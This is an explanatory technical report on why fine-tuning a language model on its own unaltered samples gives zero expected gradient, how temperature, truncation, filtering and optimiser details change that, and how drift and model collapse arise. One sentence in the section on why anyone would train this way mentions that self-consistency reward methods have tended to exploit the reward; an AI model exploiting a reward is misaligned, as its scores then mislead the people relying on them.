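# Why a language model learns nothing from its own unaltered samples, and how truncation and temperature change that

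## Language models, sampling settings and the self-training loop

Self-training means fine-tuning a language model on text it generated. If the samples are used unaltered, training does not, on average, push the model in any direction. Different sampling settings alter this. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, described a recipe from Apple, simple self-distillation (SSD), which changes the sampling settings, trains on the raw output and makes models better at writing code. Researchers disagree about whether such gains are more than a better way of extracting answers from the same model, and about whether a model can keep improving without any signal of which answers are good.

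### Tokens, contexts and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The list of tokens is called the vocabulary, and one common way to build it is byte-pair encoding. As the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture describes it, the procedure starts with single characters as tokens. It then adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text as a new token, and repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

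The context is everything the model has in front of it at a given moment: the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. For each context the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The network does not compute these probabilities directly. It first computes a score for each token, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

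p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token.

To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The picking step is called decoding. Plain sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities.

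The example used throughout has one context and a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, to which the original model gives the probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Each probability is how likely the model is to produce that token, not how likely the token is to be correct, so the correct continuation could well be C.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and fine-tuning

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

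H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. The four-token distribution has an entropy of 1.033 nats, compared with 1.386 nats for four equally likely tokens.

Cross-entropy involves two distributions. Suppose the tokens in the training text come from a distribution q, while the model predicts with p. The model incurs a penalty on each token equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so in the example an A costs 0.51 nats and a D costs 3.00. Cross-entropy is the average penalty:

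CE(q, p) = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p is from q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into log q(v) − log p(v) and rearranging gives the identity on which most of the later arguments rest:

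CE(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* to treat a wide range of training methods as attempts to match a target. When q is fixed, the entropy H(q) does not depend on the model's parameters, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, by moving p towards q. The loss is lowest when p equals q, where it equals H(q) rather than zero.

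Supervised fine-tuning uses this loss to train a model further, after its main training, on prompts paired with responses. At each position in a response, the model receives the actual preceding tokens, even if it would have produced different ones, and the loss is the penalty on the actual next token. Huang and colleagues note that the loss on a whole response equals the sum of these token-level losses, which makes it possible to analyse self-training one context at a time. An optimiser then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It estimates the gradient from a limited batch of examples, so each step combines the average update with some sampling noise.

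The target distribution, q, is the distribution that the training samples come from, so the loss pushes the model towards it. In ordinary fine-tuning q reflects what people wrote, while in self-training it comes from a model's own probabilities, possibly altered. Theoretical work often assumes that the trained model matches q exactly in every context. This simplification, called the ideal fit, helps show which direction the loss pushes the model. Real training stops short of the ideal fit, and because all contexts share one set of parameters, changing the model's predictions in one context also affects its predictions in others.

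### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Each odd token in the tail of the distribution is improbable, but as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the tail as a whole holds enough probability that plain sampling produces strange sentences fairly often. Greedy decoding avoids the tail by always taking the most likely token, but it produces generic and repetitive text. Most practical settings lie between the two.

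Temperature, T, divides every logit by T before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is again 1:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

Setting T = 2 means taking the square root of each probability. The four square roots are 0.775, 0.500, 0.316 and 0.224, which add up to 1.814, and dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.427, 0.276, 0.174 and 0.123. Setting T = 0.5 means squaring the original probabilities instead, and after the same kind of division, A's probability rises to 0.828. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero. No positive temperature changes the ranking of the tokens or reduces a token's probability to exactly zero.

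Truncation sets some probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) gives greedy decoding (k = 1) and plain sampling (k equal to the vocabulary size) as the two extremes. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that a fixed k can let gibberish through where the distribution is sharp and cut off reasonable choices where it is flat. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, adapts to the context by keeping the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. The "p" in the name is that threshold, not the model's distribution. Under either rule, the tokens kept in a given context form the retained support, S.

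| Setting | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (T = 1, no truncation) | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 1.033 |
| T = 2 | 0.427 | 0.276 | 0.174 | 0.123 | 1.281 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.144 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.552 |
| Top-2 | 0.706 | 0.294 | 0 | 0 | 0.606 |

Any row of this table can serve as a target distribution, and the identity from the previous section gives the amount a model can learn from it. With the T = 2 row as the target, the original model has a cross-entropy of 1.371 nats, of which 1.281 is the target's entropy and 0.090 is KL divergence, the part that training can remove. The divergence is zero when the target is the model's own row.

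When several settings are active, their order affects the final distribution, as the French AI company Mistral warns in its documentation, *Concept Deep Dive*. Zhang and colleagues generated their samples with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, which applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, and then samples. The top-p step rescales the probabilities of the tokens kept by top-k before adding them up. The rest of this report assumes this order, but llama.cpp, another widely used program, applies temperature last by default, according to Ewerlof's *Sampling args in llama-server*.

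With T = 2 and a top-p threshold of 0.8, the order of temperature and truncation changes the result for the four tokens. If temperature comes first, A and B together hold only 0.702, so C stays, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.487, 0.314 and 0.199. If truncation comes first, A and B hold 0.85, so C drops out, and temperature then gives A and B probabilities of 0.608 and 0.392. Someone repeating an experiment in software that uses a different order could therefore train on a different target with the same settings.

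### The loop

The self-training loop has few steps:

1. Collect a set of prompts, such as programming problems. They need no solutions.
2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the model, at a chosen temperature and truncation.
3. Fine-tune the model on those prompts and responses with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
4. Stop, or return to step 2 for another round.

Some versions add a selection step before fine-tuning, in which a person or a program discards poor responses or gives better ones more weight. Naive self-training samples at temperature 1 and uses no truncation, filter or weights. Its target distribution is the sampling model's own distribution, shown in the top row of the table.

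Sampling settings are chosen twice, once when the model generates its training data and again when someone uses the finished model, and the two choices are independent. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a training temperature from an evaluation temperature. Only the training-time settings affect the distribution the model is trained to match.

It also matters which copy of the model generates the samples. With a frozen sampler, as in Apple's recipe, all the training samples come from the original model, p0, however much the model being trained has changed. With a moving sampler, each round's samples come from the most recently updated model, and a round can be as short as a single optimiser step. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between methods with a fixed target and methods whose target depends on the current model.

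Frozen and moving samplers are identical at the start, because the model in training is still p0. They differ after the first chance deviation. Suppose a batch contains more A's than expected and the update raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.62. A frozen sampler still produces A 60% of the time, so later batches tend to pull the model back. A moving sampler now produces A 62% of the time, and the procedure doesn't retain the old value. In naive self-training with a moving sampler, every distribution the model reaches becomes the next target. Each is a fixed point, meaning that training leaves it unchanged on average.

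### Why anyone would train this way

The self-training loop is attractive mainly because it needs only prompts and the model itself, and so would avoid the drawbacks of other methods. Zhang and colleagues observe that human-written solutions to hard programming problems are expensive, and that the usual substitutes have their own requirements. A stronger model can act as a teacher, but a suitable one has to exist, and the student inherits its limits. A verifier, such as a program that runs the code against tests, has to be available for every training problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is complicated to run and can be unstable. Methods that reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer need no outside labels, but under long training they have tended to collapse or to exploit the reward.

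Self-generated text can also help preserve a model's existing behaviour. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training a model on internal company documents mixed with chat responses the model had written beforehand, so that it would not lose its ability to follow instructions. With at least 30% chat data, the model kept most of that ability, but no mixture kept all of it.

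### Four views of the loop

On one view, the unaltered loop teaches a model nothing. Zhang and colleagues call naive self-training a fixed point with no learning signal, and *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a study of repeated self-training, calls it neutral in expectation. The qualification "in expectation" matters because actual training uses finite samples.

Others stress that finite samples make the unaltered loop drift, and that it also tends to lose diversity over time when the sampler is updated along with the model. Thinking Machines saw a model get worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on its own temperature-1 samples. This is compatible with an average gradient of zero, because random sampling error can still change the model.

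Apple's researchers are more optimistic. They argue that altering the target is enough to improve a model, without anyone marking answers right or wrong. Temperature and truncation change the top row of the table into one of the other rows, so the KL divergence is no longer zero and training can reduce it.

The remaining view is that lasting improvement needs a signal of quality, because sampling settings only rearrange probabilities the model already has. Suppose C is the right token in the example. Sampling at T = 0.5 makes it rarer, and top-2 removes it. Sampling at T = 2 raises C from 0.100 to 0.174, but it raises D by a larger factor, so training still needs a signal that distinguishes C from D. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model provides this signal itself by checking several candidate solutions to each question, and it trains on those that pass. The checks can be wrong,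 and a model that approves its own mistakes may become more confident in them.

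## The view that a model learns nothing from its own unaltered samples

The claim that a model learns nothing from its own unaltered samples is based on a four-line calculation. Zhang and colleagues use it to explain why their recipe must change the sampling settings. The calculation is exact, but it describes an average over all the samples a model might produce, and it assumes a simpler training procedure than those used in practice.

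### The zero-gradient identity

Consider a single context. The model samples a token v, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to lower the penalty −log p(v). Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Since the model produces v with probability p(v), the average gradient is the sum of p(v) ∇ log p(v) over the vocabulary, apart from a minus sign that makes no difference if the answer is zero. The sum simplifies as follows:

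1. Σ p(v) ∇ log p(v) = Σ p(v) · ∇p(v) / p(v), because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its argument divided by the argument.
2. Σ p(v) · ∇p(v) / p(v) = Σ ∇p(v), because p(v) cancels.
3. Σ ∇p(v) = ∇ Σ p(v), because the sum of the gradients is the gradient of the sum.
4. ∇ Σ p(v) = ∇ 1 = 0, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

The cancellation in step 2 works only because the samples come from p, the same distribution that appears inside the logarithm. If they come from a different distribution q, the sum becomes Σ [q(v) / p(v)] ∇p(v), which is generally not zero.

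The average gradient is zero whether or not the model's predictions are correct. If C is the right token in the running example and the model gives it a probability of 0.10, the average update does not raise that probability. The gradient is zero because the sampling distribution matches the distribution in the loss. The lack of information from outside the model does not explain it, since samples drawn at temperature 2 also contain no outside information, and their average gradient is not zero.

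The same neutral point appears under a different loss. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) analyses a method that moves a model towards its own distribution at temperature T by minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖p_T). At the start of an update, the size of the gradient is proportional to 1 − 1/T, which is 0.5 at T = 2 and zero at T = 1.

### The four-token example

The result is easier to see in the logits. Suppose the model samples token x. Under the softmax, the gradient of −log p(x) with respect to the logit z_v is p(v) − 1 if v is the sampled token and p(v) otherwise. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the sampled token and lowers the others.

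| Sampled token | Share of samples | Gradient on A | Gradient on B | Gradient on C | Gradient on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.90 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.95 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Self-training does not raise A's logit on average, even though A comes up most often. The 60% of samples that are A each raise its logit by 0.40, while the other 40% each lower it by 0.60. Both effects come to 0.24, so they cancel. The changes to D's logit also cancel, because one sample in twenty raises it by 0.95 and the other nineteen each lower it by 0.05.

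For samples from any target distribution q, the average gradient on the logit z_v is p(v) − q(v). In naive self-training q equals p, so this gradient is zero for every token v. Parameters affect the loss only through the logits, so the average gradient on every parameter is also zero, whatever the network's architecture.

The loss equals the model's entropy, 1.033 nats, so the loss curve on fresh samples should stay at that value, apart from noise.

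Entropy depends on the logits, and raising A's logit by a small amount would lower the entropy by about 0.31 times that amount. Training still leaves it unchanged because the optimiser treats the sampled text as fixed data. It differentiates log p(v), but not the probabilities with which the model sampled the tokens.

### From one token to a whole response

The same four steps work if we replace v with a whole response y and sum over all possible responses, because their probabilities also add up to 1.

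A token-by-token argument gives the same result and shows that it holds at each position. The loss on a response is a sum with one term per position. At each position, the next token is sampled from the model's own distribution given the tokens before it, so the gradient of that term averages zero. The gradient of the whole loss is the sum of these gradients, so it averages zero too.

This argument holds wherever the preceding tokens came from. Harder or more varied prompts do not move the average update away from zero, and neither does text that a tool inserts into a coding agent's context, provided that the loss covers only tokens the model sampled. The average also stays at zero if a response is stopped at a maximum length and the model is trained on the part that exists. Discarding every response that reaches the maximum does shift the average, because whether a response is kept then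 depends on what the model wrote.

### Frozen and moving samplers

Everything so far concerns a model that trains on samples from its current self. With a frozen sampler, that describes only the first step. From then on, the average loss is

CE(p0, p) = H(p0) + KL(p0‖p)

The original model is the minimum of this loss, so any departure from it produces a gradient pointing back.

In the earlier case, chance raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.62. If the others fall in proportion, to 0.2375, 0.095 and 0.0475, the average gradient, p − p0, becomes 0.02 on A's logit and −0.0125, −0.005 and −0.0025 on the others, so the next average update lowers A and raises B, C and D. This correction is weak because it shrinks with the difference between p and p0. The loss is only 0.0008 nats above its minimum, and reducing the noise in the estimated gradient on A's logit to the size of the correction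 would take about 600 fresh samples in this one context.

With a moving sampler, the average gradient at 0.62 is also zero. Huang and colleagues prove that the parameters form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. The token probabilities have the same property, up to a correction proportional to the square of the step size.

Many practical schemes lie between the two, refreshing the sampler once per round instead of at every step. Within a round, the loss pulls the model back towards its state at the start of that round. In the next round, the target is the model's latest state, including any error left from the previous round.

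### Every sample earns the same reward

Reinforcement learning offers another way to read the result. There the aim is to maximise the average reward r(y) of the model's responses, and the gradient of that average is

Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y)

If every response has a reward of 1, the policy gradient becomes the sum from the zero-gradient identity. Huang and colleagues describe self-training with a moving sampler as reinforcement learning in which every response gets a reward of 1. The average reward is then always 1, so training cannot increase it. Similarly, if every response has a reward of −1, training the model away from its own samples has no effect on average.

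Common reinforcement learning methods remove a constant reward before updating the model. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in its main comparison. There, GRPO gives a coding agent eight attempts at each task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight rewards are equal, subtracting the mean leaves zero for every attempt and the group contributes no update, so Light and colleagues discard it. Naive self-training does not subtract the mean, so its individual updates are not zero even though their average is, and sampling noise can still move the model.

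On this reading, anything that gives some samples more weight than others acts as a reward. Correctness is the obvious choice, but training code can also introduce a weight by accident. Some code divides each response's loss by the response's length. Naive self-training with that code has the same average gradient as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/length, so it favours shorter answers. Dividing by the total number of tokens in a large batch nearly removes the effect, because that total varies proportionally much less than the length of a single response.

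When the samples come from a frozen copy of the model, self-training matches reinforcement learning with a constant reward only at the first step. Reinforcement learning programs often correct for out-of-date samples by weighting each one by p(y)/p0(y), the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. In self-training, this correction would make the average gradient zero everywhere and remove the pull back to the original model. Plain fine-tuning doesn't include the correction, so the pull remains.

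### How real training departs from the calculation

Zhang and colleagues sampled one response for each of about 10,000 problems and trained their instruct models for 2,500 steps of 32 sequences. If each sequence holds one response, that is roughly eight passes over the same data. On the first pass, each response is a fresh sample from p0. On later passes, the model has already trained on it, so the average over fresh samples no longer applies. Nor does p0 minimise the loss on a fixed set of long responses, because almost every context beyond the first few tokens occurs only once, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded next token a probability of 1. A model trained for many passes can therefore memorise its own samples, even though the same loss on unlimited data would return it to p0. Their thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, trained for only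 300 steps, or just under one pass.

**Weight decay** shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, whatever the data. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1, which at their learning rates would shrink an instruct model's parameters by about 0.07% over a full run if nothing counteracted it. Because this small effect always pulls parameters toward zero, training with a frozen sampler settles slightly away from p0.

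Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues used, divide a running average of recent gradients by a measure of their typical size. Gradients that average zero before this division may not average zero after it. Suppose, as an extreme case of the example in the table, that an optimiser had no memory, saw one sample at a time and divided each gradient by its own size, so that every step moved a logit by the same amount. D's logit would then fall in 95% of steps and rise in only 5%, while A's would rise in 60% and fall in 40%. The model would sharpen steadily, although the average raw gradient was zero. AdamW is much closer to neutral because it averages over many steps and each batch contains many tokens, but the martingale result for plain gradient steps still does not carry over to it exactly.

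**Dropout** switches off random parts of a network during training, usually to reduce overfitting. The samples come from the full network, but the loss applies to a thinned one, whose predictions differ, so training can bring the thinned versions into line with the full model. He, Gu, Shen and Ranzato found in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) that self-training improved translation models, and that dropout was critical to the gain. They argued that dropout makes a model give similar outputs for similar inputs, which corrects some of its mistakes. Their finding is compatible with the zero-gradient identity, because dropout makes the sampling distribution differ from the distribution in the loss.

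With regularisation, refitting a model to its own outputs can change it substantially. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studied this for regression, where a model predicts numbers and each round uses the previous round's predictions as its training targets. A penalty on complicated functions prevents the model from fitting those targets exactly. The fitted function is a weighted sum of basic shapes, and each round multiplies a shape's weight by d/(c + d), where d measures how strongly the data support that shape and c reflects the strength of the penalty.

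If c = 1, two shapes with d = 9 and d = 1 have factors of 0.9 and 0.5. If c stayed the same, their weights would fall to 73% and 12.5% of their original values after three rounds. In the paper's setting c changes from round to round, but the shape with the smaller d still shrinks faster. A few rounds of this shrinking can reduce overfitting, but many rounds make the model too simple and eventually reduce it to zero everywhere. If the model fits its targets exactly, every round returns the same function, which is the regression counterpart of naive self-training. Mobahi and colleagues show how regularisation can break a fixed point, but they worked with predictions rather than random samples of text, so their result does not measure the effect in language models.

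Even light filtering changes the target. Zhang and colleagues removed empty responses and single-line stubs before training. If a filter removes a share f of responses, the target is the original distribution restricted to the rest, and the KL divergence from that target to the original model is −log(1 − f). Removing 1% of responses gives about 0.01 nats for a whole response, while the temperature-2 target in the running example gives 0.090 nats for a single token. Such a filter provides a weak signal unless the model often produces the output that the filter removes.

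Sampling and training software can also compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, for instance because they round differently. Zhang and colleagues generated responses with vLLM but trained with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. Where the probabilities differ, training moves the model towards those that vLLM computed. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much this or the other departures contributed to their results.

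### Experiments at temperature 1 without truncation

Direct tests of the prediction are scarce. Light and colleagues ran one as a baseline for their own method, which trains a coding agent on explanations of its past attempts. They had a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, make two attempts at each of 767 software tasks, at temperature 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0. They then fine-tuned the model on those attempts, successful or not. They call this baseline simple self-distillation, but with these settings it is close to naive self-training.

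The trained model solved 47.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and the untrained model solved 44.2%. That is a gain of 2.8 percentage points, or 14 tasks, where the prediction was no change. Light and colleagues give no error bar for this baseline. If each score comes from one attempt per task, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of up to about 3 points, so the result is compatible with no effect or a modest real one.

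The other baselines make a large real effect less likely. Three methods that had a signal of quality scored slightly lower, between 45.6% and 46.8%. One trained on critiques from a stronger model, and the other two used tests to select or reward successful attempts. It would be surprising if training with no signal were truly better than all three. The ordering could be due to noise or to something all the runs share, such as extra practice with the format the agent has to use.

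The baseline also does not fully meet the conditions of the calculation. Its 1,534 attempts are enough for only six updates of 256 attempts each, so a longer run would have had to reuse them, and Light and colleagues do not state how many updates it had. They also do not report a top-k setting for it, although their main method did not use top-k. The loss also covered end-of-turn tokens that the surrounding software supplied. If the model would not have produced such a token itself, training on it creates a gradient that the zero-gradient identity does not cover. Thinking Machines observed a change in the opposite direction on a different kind of test, where its model became worse at following instructions after training on its own temperature-1 samples.

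Zhang and colleagues included the neutral case in a broader set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, on samples drawn without truncation at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and tested each resulting model at evaluation temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Under the ideal fit, the model trained at temperature 1.0 should behave exactly like the original, so their scores should match at every evaluation temperature when the other settings are the same. In a separate sweep with Qwen's recommended truncation settings, the original model's scores on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 varied little with temperature, ranging from 41.3% to 43.5%.

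Zhang and colleagues plot the individual scores and fit one curve to all five training temperatures together. The curve depends only on the product of the training and evaluation temperatures, and it accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores. This supports the general theory of how temperatures combine, in which a training temperature of 1 changes nothing. It is not a separate test of the temperature-1.0 runs, because the curve could fit well overall even if those runs had shifted by a point or two. A sharper test would be to train several copies of one model at temperature 1 with different random seeds, in a single pass over fresh samples, and compare their average score with the original model's.

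## The view that the unaltered loop drifts and loses diversity

The update is zero on average over many possible runs, but a single run can still drift. If a hundred copies of a model each train on their own samples, the average of the copies can stay where it started while every copy moves somewhere else. Several researchers therefore argue that a model repeatedly trained on samples from its latest version becomes less varied over time, even when nobody alters the samples. This has been proved for the simplest version of the loop. For gradient training the proof needs an extra condition, and much of the damage in experiments looks more like systematic error than random drift.

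### Drift by resampling

In the simplest version, each round draws N tokens from the current distribution and replaces the distribution with the observed frequencies. With N = 100, the four-token example might produce 63 A's, 22 B's, 11 C's and 4 D's, so the next round would sample from 0.63, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.04. Each token's expected frequency equals its current probability, but a token that is never drawn in a round gets a probability of zero and can't return. D has a 0.6% chance of vanishing in the first round. If its probability has drifted down to 0.01, its chance of vanishing in the next round is 37%.

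One measure of diversity is 1 − Σ p(v)², the probability that two independent draws differ. It starts at 0.565, and its expected value after one round follows in four steps:

1. The observed frequency f(v) has mean p(v) and variance p(v)(1 − p(v))/N.
2. The expected value of f(v)² is the squared mean plus the variance, p(v)² + p(v)(1 − p(v))/N.
3. Summed over the vocabulary, this gives Σ p(v)² + (1 − Σ p(v)²)/N.
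4. The expected value of 1 − Σ f(v)² is therefore (1 − 1/N)(1 − Σ p(v)²).

Each round multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/N. With N = 100, expected diversity falls from 0.565 to about 0.207 after 100 rounds. Eventually one token holds all the probability. Because the expected probabilities never change, that token is A in 60% of runs, B in 25%, C in 10% and D in 5%.

Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift and use it to explain how small populations lose rare gene variants. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that word frequencies follow the same process when each new text is sampled from the word counts of the previous one. Diversity falls more slowly as N, the number of samples per round, increases. It halves in about 69 rounds when N is 100 and in about 693,000 rounds when N is a million. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists,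 gives a biological example in which halving takes 1.38 million generations, or 28 million years.

With a frozen sampler, every round draws from p0 again, so the errors do not compound. Expected diversity drops once, to 0.559, and stays there.

Neural networks do not copy frequencies exactly. A softmax never outputs a probability of zero, so a token missing from one round of samples can reappear later. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compared several small networks with the exact process. Networks that generated sequences spread some probability onto items absent from their training data and lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. A network that generated images favoured its most common outputs and lost diversity faster.

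### Gradient noise and entropy

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues analysed fine-tuning, which takes small gradient steps instead of refitting the model from scratch. If a batch contains m responses sampled from the current model, the covariance of the estimated gradient is F/m, so larger batches reduce the noise but never remove it. Here F is the Fisher information, the average of ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ over the model's responses. In a single context, the gradient for token v's logit has variance p(v)(1 − p(v))/m, which is 0.24/m for A and 0.0475/m for D.

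The noise comes from how training estimates the gradient. In on-policy distillation, the model samples a response, and the update weights it by the logarithm of the ratio between a teacher's probability and the model's own. If the teacher is an identical copy, that logarithm is zero for every response, so no batch changes the model. In naive self-training, the average gradient is also zero, but the individual updates are not.

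With a moving sampler, the parameters form a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The expected winnings stay at zero, but their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of bets. After k steps of size η, the variance of A's logit is about 0.24kη²/m, as long as the probabilities have not changed much.

Huang and colleagues prove that this noise lowers expected entropy if entropy is concave (its graph curves downwards) along every possible update. A random step then loses more entropy in one direction than it gains in the other. For small steps, the expected change is half the curvature times the variance, so it is proportional to η²/m. With the four logits as the parameters, the expected change at the original distribution is −0.059η²/m.

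A few months earlier, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had found in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that the expected change in entropy is zero to first order when a model trains on its own current samples. They treated the second-order (η²) term as negligible, but Huang and colleagues' effect lies entirely in that term. The results are compatible because the first-order changes, though larger, average out, while the second-order changes can build up over many steps.

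The concavity assumption does not always hold. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, and exact refitting leaves the expected probabilities unchanged, so exact refitting always lowers expected entropy. Gradient training, however, changes the probabilities through the logits. With two tokens, entropy is concave in the difference between their logits only while the likelier token has a probability below about 0.82. At 0.95 it is convex, because entropy is already close to its minimum and a step towards certainty lowers it less than an equal step back raises it. Small unbiased noise in the logits then raises expected entropy.

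Many positions in ordinary text, such as the last word of a stock phrase, are at least that predictable, so the theorem does not determine whether a whole model's entropy rises or falls. The model may still become sharper in the long run, because updates shrink on average as one token takes over. A next-token distribution that drifts close to certainty therefore tends to stay there for a long time.

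### Training away from every sample

Huang and colleagues' theorem predicts the same expected fall in entropy when every sample gets a reward of −1 as when training reinforces every sample. With a reward of −1, each update lowers the probability of whatever the model just produced, but the average gradient is still zero and its variance is unchanged. They used this case to test the common explanation that entropy falls because likely tokens come up more often and so are reinforced more often. If that explanation were complete, entropy should rise when every reward is −1.

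The table applies Wang and colleagues' first-order formula to the four-token example. It gives the change in entropy from a single sample, divided by the step size η.

| Sampled token | Share of samples | Reward +1 | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.165 | +0.165 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.237 | −0.237 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.275 | −0.275 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.246 | −0.246 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 |

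With a reward of −1, 60% of updates raise entropy, and the other 40% lower it by a larger amount. Huang and colleagues expected entropy to behave this way, rising often, occasionally falling sharply, and trending downward overall.

They ran both versions on another small Qwen model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained for two passes over the problems with plain gradient steps and no momentum, which keeps the training close to the theory. They report that entropy fell over the long run under both rewards, with pronounced drops in the reversed version. They show the results as curves and do not state how far entropy fell.

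All the runs used the same random seed, so a downward entropy curve could be a trend or chance. In the four-token example, by the time noise has typically moved A's logit by 0.5, the expected fall in entropy is about 0.06 nats at the initial rate, while the random spread between runs is about 0.2 nats. Averaging a language model's entropy over many contexts smooths out some of this noise, but the contexts share parameters and so do not vary independently.

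The paper's reinforcement learning experiments offer indirect support. Methods that reduce the variance of the gradient, such as comparing each reward with a group average, slowed the loss of entropy, and the models reached similar rewards on the training set.

### Model collapse and its remedies

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the longer-term version of this worry famous in 2024 by reporting in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation trains on the previous generation's output, an effect called model collapse. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalysed their language-model results, which cover five runs of ten generations. Perplexity, the exponential of a model's average cross-entropy on real text (higher is worse), rose sharply within one generation and then levelled off. The rise depended on how much real data each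 generation kept, and Gilestro notes that keeping 10% left only minor degradation. Slow drift would build up over many generations, so a jump in the first one suggests another cause.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions, according to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026). One assumption is that each generation discards all earlier data. Mitchell's *No Model Required* (2026) summarises three theoretical results that relax it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error stays bounded if real and synthetic data accumulate. Bertrand and colleagues showed that keeping a fixed fraction of real data makes the loop stable, and Fu and colleagues showed that a constant proportion of real data is enough for transformers, the standard architecture of language models.

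In the exact refitting model, accumulation helps because each round's new samples are a smaller share of the data. Suppose we add 100 new samples to a pool each round and refit the model to the whole pool. The samples added in round t make up 1/t of the pool, so round t multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/(100t²). These factors approach 1 so quickly that expected diversity never falls below 0.556. If new samples replace the old data each round instead, expected diversity falls to 0.207 after 100 rounds.

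Gilestro treats real data as immigration into an isolated population. If each round combines m real samples with a much larger number of generated ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its value in the real data. One real sample per round preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, whatever the number of generated samples. Preserving rare items takes far more real samples. An item with a frequency of one in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 of them. Trained networks can need more real data than the formula suggests. When Gilestro's image generator was trained on its own samples, it went from thirty kinds of output to one within fifteen generations. Adding about 10% real data preserved all thirty, compared with about 5% in the exact model.

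The same formula applies if the aim is to preserve the original model, with samples from p0 in place of the real data. A frozen sampler is the extreme case in which every sample comes from p0.

### What happens to language models

In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, for nine rounds on its own text, sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. This setup is close to naive self-training with a moving sampler. Over five seeds, the number of different words in the model's output fell by 43% on average, and its perplexity on a Jane Austen novel rose to 3.8 times the starting value.

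However, the text became more diverse as measured by collision entropy, −log₂ Σ p(v)², which rose by 0.94 bits. This means the chance of two random words matching almost halved. The share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words.

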